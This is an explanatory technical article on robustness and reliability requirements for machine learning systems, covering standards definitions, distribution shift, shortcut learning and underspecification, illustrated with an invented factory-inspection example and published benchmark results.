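# Robustness and reliability requirements for machine learning systems across data conditions and application domains

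## What do robustness and reliability mean for a machine learning system?

Engineers, buyers and regulators look for robustness and reliability before they let people depend on a machine learning system. A system is reliable if it performs its intended function, under stated conditions and for a stated period, with a known and acceptable failure rate. It is robust if its performance stays acceptable when inputs or conditions differ from those in training. Both terms come from older branches of engineering and do not fit perfectly when software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules.

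To build such software, a developer collects examples, each pairing an input with a correct answer (the label), and runs an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs closely match the labels. A model can match its training examples and still do badly on new ones, so the developer keeps some examples out of training. *Information technology* (2022), a shared AI vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes validation data, which developers use to compare candidate models, from test data, which they use to assess the final one. Test data must share no examples with the other sets.

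In an invented example, a camera at Plant A photographs every metal part on a conveyor, and a model sorts the photographs into good parts and defective ones. At this plant, 2% of parts are defective. The system catches 95% of the defective parts and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 parts, 200 are defective and 9,800 are good. The system catches 190 of the defective parts, misses 10, and wrongly flags 294 of the good ones. It classifies 9,696 parts correctly, so its developers can truthfully report an accuracy of 97%. The company later moves the system to Plant B, where only 0.5% of parts are defective.

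That figure estimates, from a sample, the probability that the model's answer is correct for a new photograph from P, the process that produced the test photographs. In use, the photographs come from another process, Q, with next month's parts under next month's lamps. The test score is a guide to Q only to the extent that Q resembles P, and the score alone can't be used to tell whether it does. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft standard on statistical testing, treats a mismatch between P and Q, which can take several forms, as a robustness problem in its own right. In one of its examples, a speech recogniser built for equal numbers of men and women can score differently overall when 80% of its speakers are men, even though none of the input is unfamiliar.

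The score also does not cover everything that runs at the plant. Sorting a part into the reject bin also involves a lamp, a lens, a trigger that fires the camera, software that crops the picture, a threshold that turns the model's output into a decision, a gate, and an inspector who rechecks flagged parts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a failure that cannot be attributed to any single component, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it.

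### How the standards define the two words

Dependability engineering, which studies whether machines and computers keep working, defines reliability over time. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines *reliability* (2015) as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". The interval can be measured in hours, operating cycles or distance, as long as the engineer states the unit. The conditions include stress, surroundings and maintenance. A companion entry, *reliability* as a measure, defines R(t₁, t₂) as the probability of performing as required from time t₁ to time t₂. The general software quality model, *ISO 25010*, also defines reliability in terms of specified functions, specified conditions and a specified period. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004)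 defines it as "continuity of correct service".

The current AI vocabulary defines reliability more loosely. BIS, the Indian standards body, quotes the 2022 ISO/IEC definition in a draft standard as "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". IEC had already adopted that wording for networked devices in Electropedia's *reliability* (2020), which cites a 2018 ISO/IEC standard as the source. This definition omits the interval, the conditions and the word "failure", so a system could satisfy it by behaving consistently as intended for only a short time. The Indian drafters seem to have noticed the gap, since they add a second term, "reliability level", for failure-free operation over a specified period.

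Definitions of robustness have become stricter, to the point of being impossible to meet. *Robustness (glossary)*, from the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, preserves the 2010 ISO/IEC/IEEE wording, under which a robust system functions correctly "in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), an overview of test methods, requires an AI system to keep its performance at the same level "under any circumstances". The 2025 draft keeps that phrase. The ISO/IEC quality model for AI, quoted by arc42, also includes it, but uses "functional correctness" instead of "performance", which software engineers use to mean speed.

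No system performs equally well under all circumstances. An inspection camera, for example, cannot detect defects with its lens cap on. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft makes the definition workable by requiring testers to document the intended domain of use and state whether a test concerns unusual conditions inside that domain or conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser intended for the German spoken in Germany, a noisy microphone is an unusual condition inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it.

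A system can be reliable without being robust, or robust without being reliable. Suppose the lamps and camera at Plant A never change, and the inspection system stays within the plant's accepted failure rate for two years. That system is reliable. If a change of lamp colour would ruin its results, it is not robust to lighting, but this does no harm while the lamps stay the same. Now suppose a second system sorts parts equally well under any lamp, but its computer freezes twice a week and parts pass uninspected until someone restarts it. That system is robust to lighting but unreliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) count robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability. They also point out that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a weaker one can be very reliable within its limits.

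The standards disagree about how the two properties relate. The ISO/IEC quality model for AI treats robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability, whereas ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) lists them side by side. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because whether reliability requires a particular kind of robustness depends on the stated conditions. If they include changing lamps, the system must be robust to changing lamps to be reliable; if they exclude them, that robustness is more than the reliability claim requires. Somebody therefore has to write the conditions down.

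### What a reliability claim needs

According to Pan and colleagues, a claim of reliability is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and evidence.

Failure is harder to define for a learned model than for a pump. The dictionary entry requires operation "without failure", and a classifier makes mistakes every day. Suppose Plant A inspects 10,000 parts a day, 200 of them defective, and each defect has an independent 5% chance of slipping through. If one missed defect counts as a failure, the probability of a day without failure is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If a failure is a day on which more than 20 defects slip through, the same model has a probability of about 0.999 of getting through a day without failure, and roughly 75% of getting through a year of 250 working days. A smeared lens would make misses cluster, so they would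 no longer be independent and bad days would be more common. Avižienis and colleagues describe a dependable system as one that avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", which suits learned models better. Pan and colleagues also count unacceptable processes as failures, such as an unauthorised action or a breach of privacy on the way to a correct result.

The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, equipment and surroundings for which the claim holds. It includes the domain, ISO/IEC's term for the possible inputs described by measurable attributes. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the standard on mathematical proof, gives the example of a face detector whose faces must measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. A full envelope also includes the system's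 operators, the tools it relies on, and any expected drift or attack.

Finally, evidence combines tests before deployment with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. Pan and colleagues accept this evidence only for the exact configuration in use, so a new model version, or a new lamp at Plant A, requires retesting whatever the change might affect.

In one analysis of self-driving cars in California, a failure is a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode rather than a crash. The analysis covers 479 disengagements at four companies during public-road testing from December 2017 to November 2019, together with the miles driven. Leaving out the miles would change how the companies rank. Waymo appeared to improve over the period, but the improvement could no longer be distinguished from chance once the analysis allowed for more variation in the counts than a simple random model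 predicts. The raw counts alone would therefore reveal little about reliability, and even the full analysis doesn't measure how dangerous each disengagement was.

By comparison, "the model is 97% accurate" is a very weak claim. It combines two errors with different consequences, shipping a defective part and setting aside a good one. A gate that passed every part without inspection would be 98% accurate at Plant A but catch no defects. At Plant B, that gate would be 99.5% accurate, while the inspection system would still be 97% accurate. The claim also omits the part type, plant, lighting, period, number of test photographs and software version, and it describes only the model, although the plant depends on the whole line. A usable claim for the invented system might be: "Over three months, on part type K at Plant A with the installed camera and lamps, the line let through 10 defective parts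 and diverted 294 good ones per 10,000 inspected, according to daily manual rechecks of a random sample."

### From "must be robust" to a test

A claim describes what a system does. A requirement lays down what it has to do, and ISO/IEC define it as a statement that expresses "a need and its associated constraints and conditions". "The system must be robust" expresses a need and stops there. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, find the same defect in the European Union's AI Act, which demands robustness of high-risk systems without giving metrics or thresholds. Their remedy is to ask "robustness of what?" and "robustness to what?": which aspect of performance has to hold steady, and against which changes. For Plant A, with invented limits, the answers could read:

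> On part type K, with the installed camera and at normal line speed, the system shall catch at least 93% of defective parts and flag at most 4% of good parts, whenever lamp brightness is between 80% and 110% of nominal and the part lies within 5 degrees of its reference position. If brightness leaves that range, the system shall stop sorting and send every part to an inspector.

An engineer can test whether the system meets this requirement. The limits are slightly below the usual 95% and slightly above the usual 3%, which makes the tolerated loss explicit. The last sentence places no requirement on the model, which the 2025 draft permits because an organisation may achieve robustness by detecting the bad condition and handing control to a person.

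The 2021 ISO/IEC overview sets out six steps: state the goals and metrics, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide. If the system misses its goal, the team returns to an earlier step, where it may change the metrics as well as the plan. That is sensible when the metric was wrong, but it also lets the team relax the criteria so that the system passes. The 2025 draft partly addresses this by requiring testers to fix and justify the threshold before the assessment. They must also test each disturbance separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. At Plant A, that means testing with dim lamps alone, crooked parts alone, and crooked parts under dim lamps.

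Passing such a test is verification, which checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification meets the need. At a 93% catch rate up to 14 defective parts per 10,000 get through. If the plant's customer can tolerate only five, the system passes verification and fails validation, and no amount of further testing against the 93% limit will reveal the problem. Avižienis and colleagues allow for both cases when they define failure: a service may break its specification, or the specification may describe the intended function badly. (The "validation data" of machine learning are something else. They help a developer choose between models, and a good score on them validates nothing in the engineering sense.)

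### Natural variation and deliberate attack

Tamponi and colleagues use "natural robustness" to mean the ability to withstand changes nobody intended, such as a lamp dimming or a part slipping, and "adversarial robustness" to mean the ability to withstand inputs that someone has constructed to produce a wrong answer. Which kind a system needs depends on who might gain from its mistakes. Tamponi and colleagues regard protection against attack as crucial for a self-driving car but not necessarily relevant to an epidemiologist's forecasting model. It would become relevant at Plant A if, for example, a supplier earned money for each part the camera accepted and could mark the parts beforehand.

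Natural robustness is usually a matter of averages. The tester dims the lamp as lamps really dim, and counts the errors. The adversarial test is about the worst case. Write f(x) for the model's answer to a photograph x, d for a measure of the distance between two photographs, and ε for the largest change under consideration. The model is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

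A single exception within the distance breaks the condition. ISO/IEC give the example of a photograph correctly classified as a car, for which every rotation of up to 5 degrees must also yield "car". Testing individual rotations cannot prove this, so the 2023 standard relies on mathematical methods that return a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Such a proof is local, meaning that it covers only that photograph. Global guarantees cover all possible inputs but are harder to specify when individual inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning of their own.

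A system can pass an average-case test and still fail a worst-case one, because harmful changes may be extremely rare among all possible changes. If one change in a billion flips the system's answer, a tester who tries 10,000 at random has about one chance in 100,000 of finding it. An attacker can search for that change directly instead of trying changes at random.

A model can also be provably robust to small worst-case changes and still fail under natural variation. Suppose a proof shows that changing each pixel by up to two grey levels, on a scale of 256, never alters the model's answer for a part. If the lamp fades to 80% of its brightness, a pixel at 200 drops to 160, which is twenty times the change the proof covers. Raising ε to 40 would not help, because a hairline crack may alter its pixels by less than that, and the model would then have to give cracked and sound parts the same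 answer. The condition also requires only that the answer stay the same, whether or not it is correct. A model that called every part good would satisfy it for every photograph and every ε, but would miss all 200 defects in each 10,000 parts. A worst-case proof therefore shows that a model is reliable under natural variation only if the original answers are right and all the variation falls within the range the proof covers.

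## What goes wrong when the data change after training?

Any difference between P, the process behind the training and test photographs, and Q, the process behind those in use, is a distribution shift. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the process has changed. Write x for a photograph and y for its correct label, good or defective. The probability of meeting that photograph with that label splits into factors in two ways:

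p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the first split, p(x) is how often each photograph turns up, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the photograph. In the second, p(y) is how common each class is, and p(x|y) is how parts in that class look. q denotes the same quantities when the system is in use.

Under covariate shift, q(x) differs from p(x) but q(y|x) equals p(y|x), so the mix of photographs changes but the correct answer for any given photograph stays the same. Under label shift, q(y) differs from p(y) but q(x|y) equals p(x|y), so defects become rarer or more common but look the same. Under concept shift, the correct answer for a given photograph changes.

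The definitions overlap. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) equals p(y) p(x|y) / p(x), so label shift also changes p(y|x) for any photograph that could belong to either class. A dark line that might be a crack or a harmless scratch is less likely to be a crack in a plant where cracks are rare. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) separates concept shift from the other types by requiring both p(y|x) and p(x|y) to change.

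| Shift | Frequency of inputs | Answer for a given input | Frequency of classes | Look of each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | changes | same | may change | usually changes |
| Label | usually changes | changes if the input is ambiguous | changes | same |
| Concept | may stay the same | changes | may change | changes |

Which factor is likely to stay the same depends on the direction of causation. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) argue in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that label shift suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. An epidemic, for example, makes pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray. The same reasoning applies to cracks, which cause dark lines.

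### The same model at Plant B

The move to Plant B is a pure label shift if the parts, lamps and camera match those at Plant A and only the defect rate falls, from 2% to 0.5%. Lipton and colleagues prove that the model's error rates within each class then stay the same. The model's output depends only on the photograph, so if defective parts yield the same mix of photographs in both plants, they yield the same mix of outputs. The system still catches 95% of defective parts and flags 3% of good ones.

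The share of flagged parts that are truly defective, called precision, does not survive the move. For 10,000 parts at each plant (fractions are averages):

| Step | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 | 10,000 × 0.005 = 50 |
| Defective parts caught | 200 × 0.95 = 190 | 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 |
| Good parts | 9,800 | 9,950 |
| Good parts flagged | 9,800 × 0.03 = 294 | 9,950 × 0.03 = 298.5 |
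| All flagged parts | 190 + 294 = 484 | 47.5 + 298.5 = 346 |
| Precision | 190 / 484 = 39% | 47.5 / 346 = 14% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a part is defective by 0.95/0.03, or about 32, in either plant. But the odds before the flag, which the model doesn't affect, are 1 to 49 at Plant A and 1 to 199 at Plant B.

An inspector at Plant A sets aside about 1.5 false alarms for each real defect caught, and an inspector at Plant B sets aside more than six. A manager who watches only overall accuracy would miss this difference, because accuracy is still 97% at Plant B. Fewer defects slip through there, 2.5 per 10,000 parts instead of 10, but only because fewer parts are defective. To restore 39% precision at Plant B with the same catch rate, the model would have to flag about 0.74% of good parts instead of 3%.

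The model's probabilities become wrong too. If it gives a photograph a 50% chance of showing a defect, and this is correct at Plant A, the correct probability at Plant B is about 20%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports similar problems across 30 medical image classification tasks: poor calibration, poorly chosen decision thresholds, and test scores that no longer reflect performance.

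*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes RARE25, a medical contest that shows the size of the effect on real images. Eleven teams built detectors for early cancerous change in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that doctors monitor with a camera. The organisers measured precision at the threshold where a detector finds 90% of the diseased images. The winning team reached 32% on the full test set, in which about 12% of the images were diseased. The organisers then resampled the diseased images to one per 100 healthy ones, which is closer to routine practice, and the same detector's precision fell to 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for every real finding. The odds calculation predicts 3.3%, and a close match is expected because the organisers changed only the proportions. Class frequency alone can therefore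 reduce precision from a respectable level to one that few clinics would accept.

### Changed inputs, changed groups, changed answers

Covariate shift changes how often each kind of input occurs. A model's overall error is the average of its error on each kind of input, weighted by frequency, so the shift reduces accuracy when inputs the model handles badly become more common. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on US census and traffic records from one place or year, tested them on records from another, and split each loss of accuracy into a part due to the change in p(x) and a part due to the change in p(y|x). A model of public health insurance coverage trained on 2010 records lost 6.4 percentage points of accuracy on 2017 records, and the change in p(x) accounted for 87% of that loss.

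In images, a new hospital or a new way of working can have the same effect. One RARE25 team scored an AUC of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images, which came from two Dutch centres, but 0.771 on a separate development set. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Because AUC compares one image of each class, label shift can't explain the fall. The images themselves must have differed in ways that affected the model's scores, and Jaspers and colleagues attribute the loss to differences in imaging conditions and between centres.

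Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of groups while each group stays the same. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) define it formally as a change in p(z), where z is the group, while p(x, y|z) stays fixed. The error rate within each group then stays the same, but the overall rate changes with the mix, as happened with the speech recogniser whose users turned out to be 80% men. Using real Californian records, Liu and colleagues trained an income model on data in which 80% of people came from the younger group, aged about 25 or under, and tested it with the proportions reversed. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and none of the loss came from a change in p(y|x). A requirement for worst-group accuracy guards against this, because overall accuracy can't fall below that of the worst group, whatever the mix.

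Age was among the inputs, so this was also a covariate shift. When the inputs don't identify the group, a change in the mix of groups changes p(y|x) and has the effect of a concept shift. The clearest example in Liu and colleagues' data is a model trained in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico, and 89% of the loss came from the change in p(y|x). People with the same job and schooling had different pay in the two places. Adding a census variable on English-language ability reduced the loss from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, so much of the apparent change in the relation between inputs and income came from a missing input.

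In the tabular data that Liu and colleagues studied, 169 pairs of places or years showed a loss of more than 8 points. Changes in p(y|x), the probability of a label given the inputs, explained over half the loss in 87% of those pairs. This breakdown of the loss cannot separate a change in the rule linking inputs to labels from a change in class frequency, which also alters p(y|x). Liu and colleagues expect the problem to be less severe for photographs than for tables, because the pixels usually contain most of what a person needs to assign the label.

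Some concept shifts come from a change in the labelling rule itself, so there is no missing input to find. If a customer tightens the limit on scratches from 2 mm to 1 mm, the correct label for a photograph of a 1.5 mm scratch changes from good to defective. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* uses a moved threshold as its example and concludes that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, because the old data give no indication of the new rule.

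### Shortcuts

How much a shift harms performance also depends on which input features the model uses. Training favors any feature that predicts the label, including one that merely accompanies it. Relying on such a feature is called shortcut learning. For example, one skin cancer model relied heavily on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they already thought cancerous. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the most accurate model for those data had to use the ink, which may have recorded things the doctor knew and the photograph didn't show. That cue is missing in a clinic that runs the model before a doctor has marked anything.

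A model can use the source of its data as a shortcut. Tan and colleagues describe how a model first infers from incidental style where an example came from, then applies the rate of positive cases that source had in training. In their illustration, one hospital supplies clinical notes selected because they mention substance abuse and later sends ordinary notes, but the model keeps overestimating substance abuse there. The invented company would run the same risk if it trained one model on photographs from both plants. The model would learn to associate Plant A's conveyor, visible at the edge of the picture, with a defect rate four times that of Plant B, and would keep flagging too many defects at Plant A after the plant had fixed its presses.

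A cue can fail by giving way to something new or by parting company with the answer. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measure the two separately. They consider features z that do not determine the label, such as background or colour, and compare training (p) with use (q). For features with distinct values, their definitions amount to:

- diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over values of z that occur on one side only;
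- correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, summed over values that occur on both sides, with the inner sum over the labels.

Diversity shift and correlation shift both range from 0 to 1. If every lamp at Plant A is white and 40% of the photographs at Plant B show yellow light, the yellow ones contribute a diversity shift of ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. The standard example of correlation shift is Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green so that colour matches the label in training and goes against it in the test. Suppose half the digits are red in both sets, and red goes with the first of two labels 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Each colour contributes √(0.5 × 0.5) × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, so the two add up to 1.6, and the correlation shift is half of that, 0.8. Both colours appear in training, but a model that predicts the label from colour alone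 will be wrong on 90% of the test digits.

Most public test collections that Ye and colleagues measured show almost entirely one kind of shift, so a good result on one collection is weak evidence about the other kind. They also found some correlation shift in ImageNet-V2, a remake of the photograph collection ImageNet that people can hardly tell from the original. Correlation shift is even harder to see in tables. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Rethinking GA2Ms* with training rows in which a second column always equals the answer, so a model can copy that column and never learn the real relation. Ye and colleagues' measures assume that class frequencies and the labelling rule stay fixed, so they only complement the earlier taxonomy.

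### Equal scores, different models

The best-scoring model had to use the ink as a shortcut. In other cases, a model can score just as well without the shortcut, so its test score can't be used to tell whether it uses it. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from P but behave differently on other data.

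In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

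The size of the effect varied a good deal with the type of change. For changes in brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The variation between copies is also separate from the average loss. All the copies lost more than 50 points on pixelated images, and the seed affected only which of them lost somewhat more. The variation still matters to a buyer, because a company ships one copy. D'Amour and colleagues saw the same pattern in ten models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs. The models' scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set, although the new camera's sample had only 287 images.

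*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) found a larger effect in speech recognition six years later. Six runs adapted the same trained model on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings, differing only in the random seed. Their error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points of one another on held-out audiobooks but spread over 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, where the run with the best audiobook score did worst. Because all six runs started from the same weights, the seed mainly affected the order of the examples and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. Training without the switching-off removed little of the spread. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed mattered much less, though it still mattered on some measures. The study covers only English and one family of models.

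Underspecification weakens comparisons between models as well as guarantees about them. If two training runs of the same design can differ significantly, a significant difference between two designs may be due as much to the random seeds as to the designs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulation to estimate how much more evidence a claim of superiority then needs. At the plant, retraining the inspection model with a new seed produces a different model, and an unchanged test score doesn't guarantee that it will perform as well under dim lamps as the old one did.

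### What unlabelled data cannot show

After the move, Plant B has thousands of photographs a day but no labels unless someone inspects the parts. At Plant A, suppose that 1% of all parts have scratches between 1 mm and 2 mm, which the tightened limit now counts as defects. The model still flags only 3% of these parts, the same rate as for good parts. Out of 10,000 parts, 300 are now defective instead of 200. The system flags the same 484 parts as before, but it catches only 193 of the 300 defects (64%) and misses 107 instead of 10.

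No monitor computed only from the photographs can detect a change in how they should be labeled if the distribution of photographs stays the same. Inputs, scores and confidence are all functions of x, so if p(x) has not changed, neither have their distributions. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) states that, in general, a change is undetectable without true labels when p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) differs.

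In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested four kinds of monitor on 1.37 million consumer loans by altering the outcomes and leaving the borrowers' data unchanged. None of the monitors' readings changed in any time window. This was inevitable, since the monitors don't use outcomes, but it matters in lending, where Solozobov reports that the true outcome of a loan can take 12 to 36 months to arrive. Many real concept shifts also change the inputs, which drift detection may pick up.

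Even when the inputs visibly change, the cause can't be identified from the inputs alone. At Plant B, the system flags 346 parts in 10,000, down from 484. If the change is a label shift, the only defect rate that fits is 0.5%. But the system would also flag 346 parts if 2% were still defective and it now caught only 26% of those, in which case it would miss 148 defects instead of 2.5. Tasche (2023) makes the general point that many joint distributions of inputs and labels match the same observed inputs, so an estimate needs an assumption about what stayed fixed.

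A requirement therefore has to name the changes it expects and the things it takes to be constant. For Plant B, with invented limits, it might include:

> Between 0.2% and 2% of type K parts are defective. Good and defective parts look as they did at Plant A, under the same type of lamp and camera. A part is defective if it breaks revision 4 of the drawing. If the drawing, a press or a supplier changes, the reliability claim lapses until the system is retested. Each week an inspector labels a random sample of all parts, including those the system has passed.

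The first sentence allows for label shift and shows its effect on precision, which would be only 6% at a defect rate of 0.2%. The second rules out a change in appearance, and the third holds the concept constant. The mention of presses and suppliers covers cues that the model may be using without anyone knowing.

D'Amour and colleagues describe tests that suit these clauses, and the company should run them on the exact model it will install. It can score the model on each group of parts separately, score it under a deliberate change of equipment, and photograph the same part with and without a suspect cue to see whether the answer changes. These tests can't account in advance for a new definition of a defect, so the weekly sample has to include passed parts. After the scratch limit changed, an inspector who rechecked only flagged parts would find 193 defects instead of the previous 190 and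 miss the 107 that the model passed.

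## How much performance is lost under shift, and what reduces the loss?

Measured losses under distribution shift range from almost nothing to nearly all of a model's advantage over guessing. Accuracy can drop substantially even on a careful remake of a familiar dataset. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2 from 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. Classifiers lost about 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, and the best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

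Such a drop has three possible causes. One is chance in sampling, but with 10,000 photographs that explains only about one point either way. Developers may also have tuned their models to the old test set over years of reuse, or the two sets may differ. Recht and colleagues think tuning is an unlikely cause because the newer models, which had the most opportunity for it, lost slightly less than the older ones. Each extra point on the old photographs came with about 1.11 extra points on the new. The new set was probably a little harder, unintentionally, since keeping only its easiest photographs almost restored the original scores.

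*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. The scores below are for models trained in the ordinary way, by minimising the average loss (a measure of error) on the training examples.

| Task and shift | Measure | Familiar data (%) | Shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images, new hospital | accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Animals in photographs, new camera sites | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
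| Wheat heads in field images, new countries | detection accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Toxic online comments, worst demographic group | accuracy | 92.2 (all comments) | 56.0 |
| Code completion, new projects | accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Koh and colleagues chose these datasets because they had large performance drops, so the table doesn't show how often shifts reduce performance. They left out datasets in which a real-world shift caused only a small drop, including road scenes from new places and product reviews from new categories.

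They also warn against measuring the loss by comparing the old site's score with the new site's, because the new site may be harder for any model. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to pick out where the crop grows densely. A fairer comparison, which they used for the wheat figures, keeps the test data the same and changes the training data. The model that scored 63.3% was trained on some images from the test countries, and the one that scored 49.6% was trained on none. The 13.7-point difference is the performance lost to the shift, and it is also an estimate of how much labelled data from the new site can recover.

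Models pretrained on very large collections of data still lose accuracy under shift. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models that take a table's labelled rows as context and predict the rest without further training. On three datasets, AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060. The largest losses came in predicting high blood lead in children when household poverty differed from that in the labelled rows. The smallest losses mean little, because the home-loan dataset had only 278 test rows from the same distribution as the labelled rows, so chance alone can move its scores by about 0.03. Loza and colleagues describe the shift in that dataset as label shift, but a pure label shift leaves AUC unchanged, so any real loss there must have another cause.

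For images, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares versions of CLIP, a widely used model pretrained to match pictures with captions. A version made for robustness scored only 34.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and did worse there than standard CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same kind, was the most robust in nearly every test.

### Accuracy on the line

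Recht and colleagues' ranking of models barely changed between the old and new photographs. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models and many kinds of shift. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data, and for many shifts the points fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

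The line Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b relates a model's accuracy on shifted data to its accuracy on familiar data. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If a = 1 and b = −1, a model with 97.7% accuracy on familiar data gets 84.1% on shifted data, and a model with 84.1% gets 50%. The line explained 99.6% of the variance among 219 models on the ImageNet remake, and 98.4% among 162 models on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

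When models' scores on familiar and shifted data fall along a line, the loss under shift is predictable but not necessarily small. A buyer who faces such a shift can choose the model with the best score on familiar data, but needs labelled data from the new site to find out where the line lies. Loza and colleagues report that tabular foundation models rank in broadly the same order on familiar and shifted data, although the evidence is weak because it covers only nine models and three datasets.

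The tissue images are the best-known exception. Models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so random variation between runs doesn't explain it. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on shifted data, in the tissue images and in four of five other datasets. In those cases, accuracy on familiar data is a poor basis for choosing a model to use on shifted data.

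Tan and colleagues tested what happens when a model can use a text's source as a shortcut for predicting its class. In training, positive cases were about four times as common in one source as in the other. In the test, this ratio was reversed, while the overall shares of classes and sources stayed equal. A model's worst-group accuracy under the training ratio did not predict its worst-group accuracy under the reversed ratio. This evidence is narrower than Miller and colleagues', since it comes from five training runs per dataset instead of hundreds of different models. The strength of the shift was a much better predictor, explaining between 86% and 97% of the variance in worst-group accuracy in each of the three main datasets.

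A model that does well under one shift may not do well under another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) evaluates language models on several shifted test sets for the same task, controlling for accuracy on familiar data. It finds no clear trend, since a model that did unusually well on one shifted set might do well or badly on another.

### Do the benchmarks produce the pattern?

An average over a varied test set can rise while the result for part of it falls. Suppose Plant A makes mostly matt parts and 1% shiny ones, while at Plant B 10% are shiny. Two candidate models flag equally few good parts but differ in the share of defects they catch (all figures invented):

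| | Matt | Shiny | Overall, Plant A | Overall, Plant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 97% | 60% | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Model 2 | 94% | 85% | 93.9% | 93.1% |

Model 1 leads at both plants, as accuracy on the line would predict, yet it misses 40% of the shiny defects.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Over all 71,433 test images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the familiar collections and their accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a subset of test images with the lowest possible correlation, and found 55,000 images on which it was −0.60.

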